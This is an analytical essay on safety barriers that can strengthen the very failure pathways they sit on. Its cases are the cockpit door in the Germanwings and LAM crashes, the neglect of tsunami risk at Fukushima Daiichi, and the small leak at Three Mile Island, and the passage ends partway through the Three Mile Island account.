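A precursor is a smaller event that follows the first steps of a later disaster but stops short of the same outcome. The loss of a Mozambique Airlines (LAM) Embraer 190 on 29 November 2013 fits this definition only loosely, because it ended in a crash that killed all 33 people on board. After the first officer left the cockpit for the toilet, the captain, who was then alone, put the aircraft into a descent. The recorders captured banging on the door before the aircraft crashed in Namibia.

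The explanation became public within weeks. Euronews' *Mozambique airline captain 'intentionally' crashed* (2013) reported that the head of Mozambique's Civil Aviation Institute described a "clear intention" to crash and said the captain had locked himself in.

Little seems to have happened in the next 16 months. *E190, en route, Bwabwata National Park Namibia, 2013*, a summary of the Namibian investigation, dates a preliminary report to December 2013 and an interim one to December 2014. The investigators made their recommendations in the final report, which the Namibian government released in April 2016, more than a year after the Germanwings crash, according to FlightGlobal. The investigators asked ICAO to set up a working group on threats from both sides of the cockpit door and to write standards that would keep authorised crew from being locked out. On 27 March 2015, three days after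 the Germanwings crash, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, EASA, first recommended keeping two people in the cockpit.

The delay was partly excusable. Nobody had established the captain's motive. LAM's own manual already required two people in the cockpit, so the crash could look like a breach of company procedure, with no wider lesson about doors.

But the pathway existed before cockpit doors were reinforced. The BEA searched accident databases back to 1980 for flights endangered by a crew member's deliberate act or mental disorder, and found twelve before Germanwings. In six of them, a pilot crashed or may have crashed the aircraft, and 423 people died in total. Five of those six flights, with 390 of the deaths, happened before September 2001. The deadliest was an EgyptAir flight in October 1999. The captain left a relief co-pilot alone in the cockpit and returned to find the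 aircraft diving. The two men fought over the controls, and 217 people died.

The people who wrote the door rules could therefore have known that pilots sometimes crash their own aircraft. None of the five earlier crashes, as the BEA describes them, involved a pilot who was locked out, so the rule writers would have had to infer the danger of the new lock. That inference was not hard, and the LAM crash later showed the danger directly.

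### Why the BEA left the door alone

The BEA considered three ways to let a locked-out pilot back in or prevent lockouts: a fingerprint reader that recognises the crew, a key for the pilot who leaves, and an armoured door behind the front toilet, so that pilots would never have to leave the protected area. It recommended none of them because it believed that each would weaken security or add cost for little or no gain in security. "A door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides," it concluded, and it judged attacks from the cabin to be the greater risk.

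This argument is strong against the fingerprint reader and the key, since a hijacker who can overpower a pilot outside the door can use that pilot's finger or key. It is weaker against moving the door, which would take a toilet away from passengers but would not help a hijacker. A German government task force recommended no short-term change to the lock, but wanted designers to examine such layouts for future aircraft.

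The BEA published no figures for the two risks, but it identified the danger from inside the cockpit, weighed it against the other risk and gave its reasons. That danger is better described as a neglected pathway before 2015 and an accepted one from 2016.

A cockpit lock has also protected a flight from its own captain. In March 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent on a flight from New York to Las Vegas and left the cockpit. His first officer brought in an off-duty captain and kept the incoherent one out, and passengers restrained him. A lock that always opened for a captain would have let him back in. EASA's *Task Force on Measures Following the Accident of Germanwings Flight 9525* cited this flight in its report of July 2015 when it decided to leave the locks unchanged.

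### The two-person rule

Instead of changing the door, airlines could make sure that no pilot was ever alone behind it by having a flight attendant stay in the cockpit whenever one pilot left. Airlines first did this soon after the 2001 attacks, but the purpose then was to have somebody check the area outside the door before cameras were available. Some kept the practice after installing cameras. In the United States, the FAA required it. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, had no such rule. The Los Angeles Times' *Q&A* on cockpit doors, published in the week of the crash, reported that German airlines adopted one within hours.

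The two-person rule may help because the attendant can open the door and because another person's presence may interrupt someone who is about to end his life. Neither benefit is certain. The Japan Airlines crash of 1982 and the Royal Air Maroc crash of 1994, both on the BEA's list, happened with a second pilot in the cockpit, and the LAM crew had a two-person rule but ignored it.

Pilots' unions disliked the two-person cockpit rule. The European Cockpit Association's position paper *Minimum Occupancy of the Flight Deck* (2016) argued that the post-crash measures did not rest on a thorough threat and risk assessment and that the accident was extremely rare. The BEA warned that the rule puts an additional person in the cockpit, who might be a threat. The rule also means opening the door more often. EASA's task force looked for evidence of such harm and found none. Neither EASA nor the FAA knew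 of any incident caused by a cabin crew member in the cockpit, although many airlines had used the procedure for years.

In July 2015 the task force kept the recommendation to have two people in the cockpit. It also saw no need for immediate changes to the lock, partly because a second person would limit its misuse. A year later EASA let each airline decide whether to have the two-person rule, but the lock stayed as it was.

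Lufthansa later dropped the procedure after judging that it brought no improvement. In 2024 one of its co-pilots became incapacitated while the captain was out of the cockpit, and the aircraft flew on autopilot for about ten minutes with nobody supervising it. AirlineGeeks' *A321 Flew 10 Minutes With No Pilot Supervision* (2025) reports that Spanish investigators concluded the incident showed the benefit of having a second authorised person in the cockpit and made a recommendation to EASA.

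On 18 May 2026, EASA went back to recommending two authorised people in the cockpit throughout the flight (*Minimum Cockpit Occupancy*, 2026). It now judges that two-person policies have not introduced risks greater than the risk of a pilot being locked out, and points to experience in the United States, China and Japan, where the policy is mandatory. It also cites research it commissioned, which found that reinforced doors can create safety risks when a pilot is incapacitated.

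The recommendation is still not binding in Europe. An airline can do without the second person in the cockpit if it shows its national authority, in a documented risk assessment, that doing so is equally safe. Aircraft with no spare cockpit seat and flights with fewer than two cabin crew are exempt.

### Was the door worth having?

In 2008 Mark Stewart of the University of Newcastle in Australia and John Mueller of Ohio State University compared the cost of hardened doors with that of armed air marshals. The abstract of their *Cost-Benefit Analysis of US Aviation Security* puts the annual cost per life saved at $800,000 for the doors and $180 million for the marshals. The doors therefore cost less than the $1 million to $10 million per life saved that American regulators aim to spend.

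These figures rest on assumptions that Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008) quotes from the paper. The doors cost $40 million a year and cut the risk by 16.67%, while the marshals cost $900 million and cut it by 1.67%. Dividing $40 million by $800,000 per life saved gives 50 lives saved a year. If that is 16.67% of the risk, the total must be 300 deaths a year, or roughly one attack on the scale of 2001 every ten years. The marshals' figures give the same total.

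The calculation leaves out people who die because of the door. The LAM and Germanwings crashes together killed 183 people, or about 14 a year averaged over the 13 years from 2002 to 2015. A rough correction for these deaths shows how much the result depends on the assumed frequency of attacks.

| One attack on the scale of 2001 every | Lives the doors save per year | Cost per life saved | Lives saved minus 14 lost to lockouts |
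|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50 | $0.8 million | +36 |
| 35 years | 14 | $2.8 million | 0 |
| 100 years | 5 | $8 million | −9 |

This correction is deliberately unfavourable to the door. It compares lives saved in the United States alone with deaths in the rest of the world, and ends the period at the worst crash. It also assumes that all 183 people would have lived if the other pilot had been able to get in, which the EgyptAir crash makes doubtful. However, the 16.67% is an untested assumption. Doors also protect buildings and the wider economy. According to the Reason Foundation, Stewart and Mueller later acknowledged that their 2008 method ignored these losses. In later work they instead calculated how likely an attack would have to be for a measure to pay for itself.

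The door was probably worth having, even counting the lockouts. The two-person rule would have made it a better safeguard with little added burden, and American airlines already had both.

### The American second barrier

A locked cockpit door gives no protection while a pilot has it open, and the 9/11 hijackers had planned to exploit such moments (Congressional Research Service, 2023). A 2018 US law therefore directed the FAA to require a second barrier on the cabin side, which the crew closes whenever they open the cockpit door in flight. The barrier has to delay an attacker long enough for somebody to shut the main door. The FAA estimated that buying and installing one would cost $35,000 per aircraft.

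The rule took effect in August 2023 and was to cover aircraft built from August 2025. Airlines asked for two more years because the FAA had not yet certified a barrier, and Shepardson of Reuters reported that the agency granted a one-year extension. Safety+Health gives the new date as 25 August 2026, but AVweb's *JetBlue Seeks FAA Extension Over A220 Cockpit Barrier Delay* gives 31 July.

Two airlines then asked for another year. Horizon Air said a certified barrier did not fit the galley of its Embraer E175s, and JetBlue said Airbus would not have one ready for the A220 in time. The outcome of both requests is unclear. Airlines do not have to refit older aircraft, so most of the American fleet will fly without the barrier for years.

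The second barrier does not help a locked-out pilot. The BEA examined a similar panel at one airline and concluded that it would not have prevented the Germanwings crash. The barrier could, however, make the two-person rule safer, because an attendant and a pilot would swap places behind it while it is closed.

### A barrier that strengthens another pathway

The door made an existing pathway, a pilot deliberately crashing the plane, harder to interrupt. It did not cause displacement, because the co-pilot was not a hijacker who switched routes after giving up on the cabin.

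It did this by removing a barrier on that pathway, the other pilot. Under the 1% rule, medical standards for aircrew accept a small risk that a pilot will become incapacitated in flight, because a second pilot can take over. The BEA pointed out that this works only if the second pilot is in the cockpit. In 1999 the EgyptAir captain got back to the controls but could not save the aircraft, while the Germanwings captain was locked out and never reached them.

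The owners of a holiday cottage could make the same mistake by putting bars on the back window, which would keep burglars out but also trap the family in a fire. This can happen without any burglar changing his plans. The effect can therefore occur in accidents as well as attacks, as it did in 2024 when the Lufthansa co-pilot fell ill.

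## Earthquake protection and the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 one of the largest earthquakes ever recorded struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, on the north-east coast of Japan, and left no sign of serious damage to its safety equipment. Within an hour the tsunami it caused flooded the site, and over the next four days three of the plant's six reactors melted down. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had calculated in 2008 that water could reach more than 15 metres there, but the plant's seawalls could hold back only 5.5 metres.

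The tsunami killed more than 15,000 people along the coast. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs, 2012), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, puts the number of people who had to leave the area around the plant at over 300,000. It also cites an early Japanese government estimate that the reactors released about 15% as much radiation into the air as the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

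### Why a reactor needs cooling after it shuts down

A running reactor produces heat by splitting atoms. Control rods that slide into the core stop the splitting, but the fuel stays highly radioactive and its decay continues to produce heat, known as decay heat. Operators have to remove this heat for months, even after a routine shutdown. If they can't, the water around the fuel boils away and the uncovered fuel melts. The metal tubes that hold the fuel also react with the steam to form hydrogen, which can explode.

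Fukushima Daiichi removed its decay heat with seawater drawn in by pumps on the shore. The plant's electricity came from the national grid or, if the grid failed, from diesel generators on the site. If the diesels also failed, batteries could run the instruments and controls for eight hours, giving staff time to restore power.

The reactors also had emergency cooling that needed no mains power. At Unit 1, steam from the reactor condensed in pipes running through tanks of cold water and flowed back by gravity. At Units 2 and 3, the reactor's own steam drove a pump. But operators still needed battery power to control the valves.

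### What happened on 11 March

The fullest account of the accident is *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compiled with about 180 experts from 42 countries. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46, when Units 1–3 were running at full power and Units 4–6 were shut down for refuelling and maintenance. Sensors detected the shaking, and the three running reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake knocked out every power line to the plant, and the diesel generators started automatically, as designed. Unit 1 cooled too fast, so its operators switched its water-tank cooling system off and on to protect the reactor vessel.

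About 40 minutes after the earthquake, the seawalls held back the first wave. Ten minutes later a much larger wave went over them. It wrecked the seawater pumps on the shore, poured into the reactor and turbine buildings and flooded the electrical equipment on the lower floors. Eleven of the twelve diesel generators in service stopped. (Other accounts give twelve of thirteen, apparently because they include a generator that was not in service.) Water also reached the batteries or their connections at Units 1, 2 and 4, and within about 15 minutes the operators of Units 1 and 2 had lost their instruments.

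The operators had switched off Unit 1's water-tank cooling just before the power failed, and now could not tell whether it was running. When a few indicator lamps came back at 18:18, they saw that the valves were closed and tried to open them, but the system did not respond. By then the fuel was melting or about to melt.

The steam-driven pumps at Units 2 and 3 ran for roughly 70 and 35 hours, although the designers had counted on only four. In each reactor, fuel damage began seven or eight hours after the pump stopped.

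Staff tried to inject water with fire engines, but these worked only when reactor pressure was below about 8 bar, and Unit 1 was still at around 70. Lowering the pressure meant opening valves, which also needed power. Workers took the batteries out of their own cars to power some of the instruments. Debris from a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 then cut a cable and a hose that workers had laid to Unit 2, and another hydrogen explosion at Unit 3 damaged hoses and fire engines.

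Units 5 and 6 avoided meltdown because one diesel generator at Unit 6 kept running and a line TEPCO had installed years earlier let the two units share power. Staff brought both units to cold shutdown on 20 March.

### How one flood disabled several barriers

On paper, the plant had many barriers between a power cut and a meltdown.

| Barrier | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines from the grid | Run the normal cooling | The earthquake cut all of them |
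| Ten water-cooled diesel generators | Replace the grid | The flood destroyed the pumps that cooled them and soaked many of the generators |
| Three air-cooled diesel generators | Replace the grid without using seawater | The flood ruined the switchgear of two, and one kept running |
| Batteries | Run instruments and valves for eight hours | Water disabled them at Units 1, 2 and 4, and those at Unit 3 lasted about 30 hours |
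| Seawater pumps | Carry heat to the sea | The wave destroyed them |

The IAEA describes the flooding as the common cause of the loss of diesel power, most of the battery power and the seawater cooling. Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, the principle that several independent levels of protection should back each other up. The flood defeated the first three levels at once and left the operators without the means to carry out the fourth, which was supposed to limit a severe accident.

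The air-cooled generators show how hard it is to make barriers independent. They needed no seawater, so losing the shore pumps could not stop them, and the water apparently left all three intact. But two of them could not supply the plant because the switchgear that connected them to it was in a basement that flooded. The third, which kept working, was in a separate building on higher ground. Using a different type of diesel protected against a fault in the cooling water, but not against a flood that could reach the electrical connections.

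The grid and the diesel generators were not independent either. An undersea earthquake strong enough to send a large tsunami ashore is also likely to bring down power lines on that coast, so the plant would probably need its diesels when they might flood.

### The flood estimates

A tsunami's height is the water level at the shoreline. Its run-up, which can be much higher, is the highest level the water reaches on land. This section gives both in metres above the plant's reference level, which is close to mean sea level.

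TEPCO planned the plant in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. It placed the seawater pumps at 4 metres, the main buildings of Units 1–4 at 10 metres, and those of Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres.

| Year | Water level in metres | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 3.1 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile |
| 2002 | 5.7 | Method of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers |
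| 2008 | 8.4–10.2 at the shore, up to 15.7 on the site | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima |
| 2008 | 8.7–9.2 at the shore | Trial calculation with a model of the tsunami of 869 |
| 2009 | 6.1 | The 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data |
| 2011 | About 13 at the shore, 14–15 over much of the site | The actual tsunami |

The tsunami height estimated in 2002 was already above the level of the pumps. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), neither reviewed TEPCO's calculation nor changed the licence. After the 2009 estimate, TEPCO raised the motors of some pumps, but it did nothing to keep water away from the diesel generators.

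One assumption explains most of the difference between 6 metres and 15. The civil engineers' method divides the sea off eastern Japan into eight segments and gives each one the largest earthquake in its historical record. The record for the sea off Fukushima contained no great earthquake, so the method assumed a modest one there. In the same year, 2002, a government research body called the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion took another approach. It considered that a great earthquake could happen along the stretch of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, even though none was on record there. (The trench is the line on the seabed where one tectonic plate slides under another.)

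In 2008, TEPCO's engineers tested this idea by modelling an earthquake off Fukushima on the one that had struck further north in 1896. Risk Frontiers' *Ten Years After the 2011 Tohoku, Japan Earthquake and Tsunami* reports that they calculated a run-up of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the water reached 15.5 metres in 2011. The close match is partly luck, because the calculation assumed an earthquake of magnitude 8.3, and the 2011 earthquake, at magnitude 9.0, released about eleven times as much energy. But the calculation correctly showed that water could rise several metres above the ground floor of the reactor buildings.

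### Where the attention went

Japan's nuclear industry took earthquakes seriously. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the guidelines that NISA applied, issued new rules on earthquake safety, and NISA had the plants check themselves against them. In 2007 an earthquake exceeded the design basis of another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The seismic design basis was then raised at plants including Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO also built an emergency centre at Fukushima Daiichi on foundations that isolate it from shaking. The centre opened in July 2010, and staff ran the accident response from it.

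The earthquake protection worked. The shaking in March 2011 was significantly stronger at Units 1–5 than the designers had estimated, yet the IAEA found no indication that it had caused notable damage to safety equipment. A commission of the Japanese parliament suspected that the earthquake had damaged some equipment before the wave arrived, but later investigations have not supported this.

Tsunamis received far less attention than earthquakes. The basic design guide, last updated in 1990, does not mention them and covers them only through a general clause on natural phenomena other than earthquakes. The 2006 earthquake guidelines were the first to mention them explicitly. They required plants to withstand a tsunami that "could be appropriately postulated to occur even if rarely", but gave no height or method for determining one. No tsunami expert had helped to draft this requirement. One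 NISA official told Acton and Hibbs that much of the agency's funding went to earthquake safety, which marginalised tsunami safety, but no published budget gives the actual proportions.

Japan's neglect of tsunami defences was specific to its nuclear plants. The country spent heavily on such defences elsewhere, including a breakwater at the port of Kamaishi, north of Fukushima, that took three decades to build and cost well over a billion dollars.

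Protection against earthquakes also made the flood more damaging, much as the cockpit door made it harder to stop a pilot who wanted to crash. The plant's site was originally a bluff about 30 metres above the sea. TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres, partly to put the reactors closer to bedrock, which shakes less, and partly to make it easier to pump seawater and land heavy equipment. The designers also put the diesel generators and batteries low in the buildings to reduce shaking. Safety experts told Acton and Hibbs that the emergency equipment would have been just as safe from shaking on higher ground if it had sat on an earthquake-resistant platform.

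Confidence that grid power would return quickly made matters worse. The 1990 guide required a plant to survive a "short-term" loss of all mains and diesel power, which the industry took to mean 30 minutes or less. One Japanese executive said his colleagues had expected the grid to return within about half an hour. Reconnecting Units 1 and 2 took nine days.

### The tsunami of 869

Chroniclers recorded a huge tsunami on the plain around Sendai, north of the plant, in the year 869. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) point out in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that a standard 1974 catalogue of Pacific tsunamis listed it as one of the strongest in the region and cited 19 earlier studies. This contradicts the argument, made by some commentators after the accident, that scientists had not documented the tsunami until 2001.

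More recently, geologists found layers of sand and mud that tsunamis had left inland, and concluded that very large tsunamis reached the region about once every thousand years. If that rate applied at the plant, the chance of one during 40 years of operation would be about 4%. Under IAEA guidance, plants should prepare for events expected only once in 10,000 years. But the evidence came mostly from further north and did not establish how high the water had been at Fukushima.

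TEPCO looked for tsunami deposits near the plant. According to one account it found none, and according to another it found some to the north, up to 4 metres above sea level, and judged them unimportant. A lack of deposits would have been weak evidence against past tsunamis, because a tall cliff stood on the site before TEPCO cut it down.

In June 2009 Yukinobu Okamura, a tsunami expert at a government research institute, asked a panel on nuclear regulation why it had ignored the new evidence on the 869 tsunami. He called the omission unacceptable. According to the Associated Press report *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012), the head of NISA's earthquake-safety section eventually called a meeting after hearing of this research. It was held on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami struck, and lasted 30 or 40 minutes. TEPCO brought a three-page paper that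 put the possible tsunami at up to 10 metres and promised a new assessment of Fukushima by October. The official said he was seeing the figures for the first time and had asked for a speedy response, while TEPCO replied that the government had ordered no immediate action.

A warning at that meeting could not have saved the plant, but one in 2008 might have.

### The flood at Blayais

A flood had already come close to disabling the Blayais nuclear plant in France in December 1999. A storm at high tide pushed water over the plant's dikes, higher than its design basis allowed for. The water flooded two reactor units and cut part of their power, some telephone links and the road to the site. Inspectors found that the dikes were too low and that water could get into rooms with emergency equipment. Blayais was a precursor of Fukushima, though the flood was caused by a storm rather than an earthquake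 and the operators shut the plant down safely.

The French regulator took Blayais as a sign that its method of estimating floods was wrong for every site. It ordered all nineteen French nuclear stations to reassess the risk, waterproof the lower parts of their buildings and protect the rooms with emergency equipment, and some had to raise their dikes. The work took seven years and cost €110 million, just under €6 million per station. The Nuclear Energy Agency, to which Japan belongs, also studied the incident. Japanese officials told Acton and Hibbs that Japan's safety experts knew about it but had not rigorously re-examined Japanese plants.

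The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 flooded the seawater pumps of a plant near Madras. The reactor shut down safely, but seawater pumps were among the equipment that later failed at Fukushima.

### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, roughly 120 kilometres north of Fukushima Daiichi, was the nuclear plant closest to the source of the earthquake. The tsunami there was about 13 metres high, almost the same as at Fukushima Daiichi, but Onagawa shut down safely.

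The Tohoku Electric Power Company, which owned the Onagawa plant, had started from an estimate similar to TEPCO's. In 1968 its engineers interviewed local people and put the likely maximum at about 3 metres, based on the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. But they also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose local heights were unknown, and set the plant at 14.8 metres. According to accounts collected by Acton and Hibbs, this was because a civil engineer who knew the coast insisted on higher ground. In 2002 the company applied the same civil engineers' method as TEPCO and got 13.6 metres, because the historical record for its part of the coast contained much larger earthquakes. The method gave only 5.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, a short way down the coast, and the difference should have caused concern.

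The earthquake lowered the ground at Onagawa by a metre. This left the site at 13.8 metres, according to the American Nuclear Society table of plant heights, only 80 centimetres above the water. Seawater still got into the basement of one reactor building through a pump conduit. The site's height explains why the water did so little damage, but it was not the only difference from Fukushima Daiichi. Onagawa also kept one of its five power lines and at least two of its eight diesel generators.

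The nearby Fukushima Daini plant supports this caution. TEPCO ran it too, and a tsunami of about 9 metres damaged nine of its twelve diesel generators. One power line survived, however, and the operators shut the reactors down.

At the Tokai plant, further south, the owner had been building a wall around the seawater pumps and sealing the gaps where pipes entered. It finished the wall two days before the tsunami. Water got into the pit that workers had not yet sealed and disabled one diesel's cooling pump, but the sealed pit stayed dry, so the other two diesels kept running. Without this work the plant would probably have lost all three.

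### The argument that the accident was preventable

Acton and Hibbs argue that TEPCO and NISA might have recognised the danger if they had followed international practice, and that the plant would have survived if they had then upgraded it. They chose "might" to allow for hindsight bias. To support the second claim, they list measures that were in use elsewhere, such as putting emergency power on higher ground or in watertight rooms, protecting the seawater pumps and adding another way to remove heat. Taiwan's Chinshan plant, with reactors of essentially the same design as Units 2 and 3, stood at 12 metres and had gas turbines at 22 metres and water reservoirs at 62 metres.

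Their comparison with other countries has limits. The stress tests that European regulators ran after 2011 showed that few of their countries required plants to have a backup to the sea or river for removing heat. Many other plants also lacked some of the protection missing at Fukushima.

The tsunami engineers Synolakis and Kânoğlu are harsher. They examined a study that TEPCO presented in November 2010, four months before the accident, which concluded that the plant was safe for a water level of 5.7 metres. The study gave almost the same water height for an enormous earthquake off Chile as for a modest one just offshore, and apparently did not calculate how far the water would climb over the site. They say any experienced tsunami engineer would have questioned it.

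Synolakis and Kânoğlu also argue that the plant was lost because its diesel generators sat too low, and that raising them by about 6 metres would have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This is probably too simple. Two air-cooled generators survived the flood but were useless because water had ruined their switchgear, so a real solution would also have had to raise or seal the switchgear and batteries. A committee of the US National Academies argued that even raising the generators, batteries and switchgear might not have been enough. Synolakis and Kânoğlu compare this argument to that of a driver who didn't keep his distance and pleads that his brakes might have failed anyway.

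Partial measures, such as watertight doors and a few raised electrical cabinets, would still have been worth buying with only a modest chance of working. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court put TEPCO's losses from the accident at about 13.3 trillion yen, or $90 billion. If a flood on this scale had one chance in a thousand each year, the expected loss was about $90 million a year. At one chance in a hundred thousand, it was almost $1 million a year.

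### TEPCO's defence

TEPCO told Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, that its 2008 calculation had assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". It said its engineers had borrowed a model from elsewhere because no great tsunami had started off Fukushima before. The researcher behind the model of the 869 tsunami had himself said that it needed more surveys before anyone applied it to the plant. In 2009 TEPCO and other companies therefore asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the models, a review that would take about three years. TEPCO later pointed out that the real earthquake was much larger than the one in either calculation.

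Part of this is fair. Hardly anybody in Japan expected a magnitude 9 earthquake on this coast. In January 2011 the government's earthquake experts repeated a forecast of an earthquake of around magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi, the region near Sendai, within 30 years. A company cannot rebuild a plant after every preliminary calculation, and asking the civil engineers for a review was a reasonable way to decide on a new design basis.

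Doubt about the 2008 tsunami estimate did not justify doing nothing in the meantime. The IAEA found that TEPCO took no interim measures in response to the higher estimates and that NISA did not demand any. The known documents contain reasons for the doubt, but they do not compare the risk of waiting three years with the cost of temporary protection. This makes the flood a neglected pathway, at least from 2008. The case for calling it neglected before then is weaker, because TEPCO had applied the method that Japanese engineers had agreed on.

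### What the courts decided

Japanese courts have considered the accident in three kinds of case, which press reports sometimes confuse. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*, by the Japanese anti-nuclear group CNIC, describes most of the rulings.

| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| Were three former TEPCO executives guilty of criminal negligence? | No. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2019 and the High Court agreed in 2023. In March 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittals of two final, and the third had died. |
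| Did the state have to compensate victims alongside TEPCO? | No. The Supreme Court ruled on four cases in June 2022 and overturned three lower rulings against the state. One of the four judges dissented. |
| Did four former executives have to pay TEPCO for its losses? | The Tokyo District Court said yes in 2022 and ordered them to pay 13.3 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court reversed this on 6 June 2025. |

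The 2022 award would have gone to the company, because its shareholders had sued on its behalf. The district court held that the executives had neglected experts' long-term tsunami predictions. The High Court, however, held that those predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). It said the defendants could not "be found to have had this foreseeability" before the earthquake (Taipei Times, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

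JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) attributes a prediction of a tsunami of up to 15.6 metres to the government's 2002 assessment. That assessment described where earthquakes could happen, and the figure of over 15 metres came from TEPCO's own calculation in 2008. The difference matters for foreseeability because TEPCO had only a general warning from an outside body in 2002, but by 2008 its engineers had calculated a water level for its site.

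The High Court's ruling is evidence against the harshest view of the executives, since the judges concluded that the science did not oblige them to act at once. But the standard for holding someone personally liable for 13.3 trillion yen is much higher than the one an engineer should use when deciding whether to waterproof a room. CNIC also reports testimony from the criminal trial that TEPCO employees had asked for tsunami measures and that the executives delayed and rejected them. The courts did not find this enough to convict anyone, but it suggests that some people inside the company thought the 2008 calculation was good enough to act on.

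## Large pipe breaks and the stuck valve at Three Mile Island

The flood at Fukushima Daiichi far exceeded the plant's design basis, but the fault at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, 32 years earlier, was much smaller than the accident that engineers had built that plant to survive. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in the plant's second reactor, and the crew, following their training, cut back the emergency cooling water. About half of the reactor's core melted.

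Two weeks later President Carter appointed a 12-member commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. The commission published its report, *The Need for Change*, in October 1979. In a magazine article that December, *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, Kemeny (1979) called the fault that began the accident "extremely small and unimportant".

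### The largest break

The reactor was a pressurised water reactor, which keeps its cooling water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure so that the water stays liquid above 300 °C. Pumps drive this water through the core, where it cools the fuel, and then through steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water, the feedwater. The feedwater boils, and its steam drives the turbine. Engineers call a leak of the cooling water a loss-of-coolant accident.

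In the worst case, the largest pipe, up to about 90 centimetres across, breaks completely and water pours out of both ends. The pressure collapses within seconds, most of the water flashes into steam, and the fuel begins to overheat. Tanks of water under gas pressure then empty into the reactor, and large low-pressure pumps take over. The tanks and pumps have to work automatically, because no operator could act in time.

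Large pipe breaks dominated American reactor licensing in the 1970s. In 1971, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might escape through the break before it reached the core. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, began hearings on the problem in January 1972 that filled more than 20,000 pages of transcript. Its new rules, issued at the end of 1973, required companies to show by calculation that the metal tubes around the fuel would stay below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C). The government also built a test reactor in Idaho to stage large breaks, and ran the first such test with a nuclear core in December 1978, less than four months before the accident at Three Mile Island.

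This effort rested on the idea that a plant able to survive the largest break could survive smaller ones. The rules required companies to calculate the effects of breaks of several sizes, but mainly to find the one that heated the fuel most. The calculations also assumed that the emergency pumps would keep running, apart from any single failure. The Kemeny Commission found that people in the industry and the NRC had concentrated on the largest accidents because they believed they need not worry much about lesser ones.

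Preparing for a large event also covers a small one when the small event places the same demands on the system, only weaker, just as a shelf that holds 30 kilograms will hold 10.

### Why a small leak is a different accident

After a small leak, the pressure in the reactor can stay high for hours. Much of the equipment that protects a plant from the largest break then goes unused, because the gas-pressurised tanks do not empty and the low-pressure pumps cannot push water in. Only the high-pressure injection pumps can do that, and they deliver far less water. The leak is also too small to carry away all the decay heat, so the reactor still needs its steam generators.

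A small leak also gives people time to intervene, but to do so correctly they have to understand what is happening. A broken main pipe would be obvious to anyone in the control room. Three Mile Island, however, had no gauge for the water level in the reactor vessel. Operators judged it from the pressuriser, a tall tank connected to the cooling loop that holds water with a cushion of steam above it. Normally, if there is water in the pressuriser, the rest of the loop is full.

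That inference fails when the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, where the relief valve is. Steam escapes through the valve, and water rises in the tank to take its place. As the pressure falls, water elsewhere in the loop starts to boil, and the steam pushes still more water into the pressuriser. Similarly, when somebody opens a shaken bottle of lemonade, froth climbs the neck while the bottle loses its contents.

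### What happened on 28 March 1979

The second reactor had been in commercial operation for three months and was running at 97% power. Workers had been trying to clear a blockage in the equipment that purifies the feedwater when the feedwater pumps stopped shortly after 4 a.m.

| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feedwater pumps stop and the turbine shuts down |
| 3 seconds | Rising pressure opens the relief valve on the pressuriser |
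| 8 seconds | Control rods drop and stop the chain reaction |
| 13 seconds | The pressure is low enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
| 2 minutes | The high-pressure injection pumps start automatically, at about 3,800 litres a minute |
| About 4½ minutes | The crew stop one pump and cut the other to under 400 litres a minute |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds the backup feedwater blocked by two closed valves and opens them |
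| 15 minutes | A disc on the tank that collects the escaping water bursts, and water spills into the reactor building |
| 1 hour 13 minutes to 1 hour 41 minutes | The crew switch off all four main coolant pumps, which are vibrating badly |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The crew close a block valve behind the relief valve, which ends the leak |
| 15 hours 50 minutes | The crew restart a main coolant pump and restore steady cooling |

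The closed valves on the backup feedwater attracted much attention after the accident. Maintenance staff had probably left them shut after a test two days earlier. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the resulting eight-minute delay in feedwater did not significantly affect the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

The relief valve mattered far more. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the control system was sending power to open the valve. The company had installed the light after an incident a year earlier, when the same valve opened and the control room had no indicator for it.

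Two minutes into the accident, the automatic system correctly began to refill the reactor. But the water level in the pressuriser was rising fast, and the operators had learned in training never to let that tank fill completely, because without the steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut back the pumps, told the commission that the rising level made him think they were putting in too much water.

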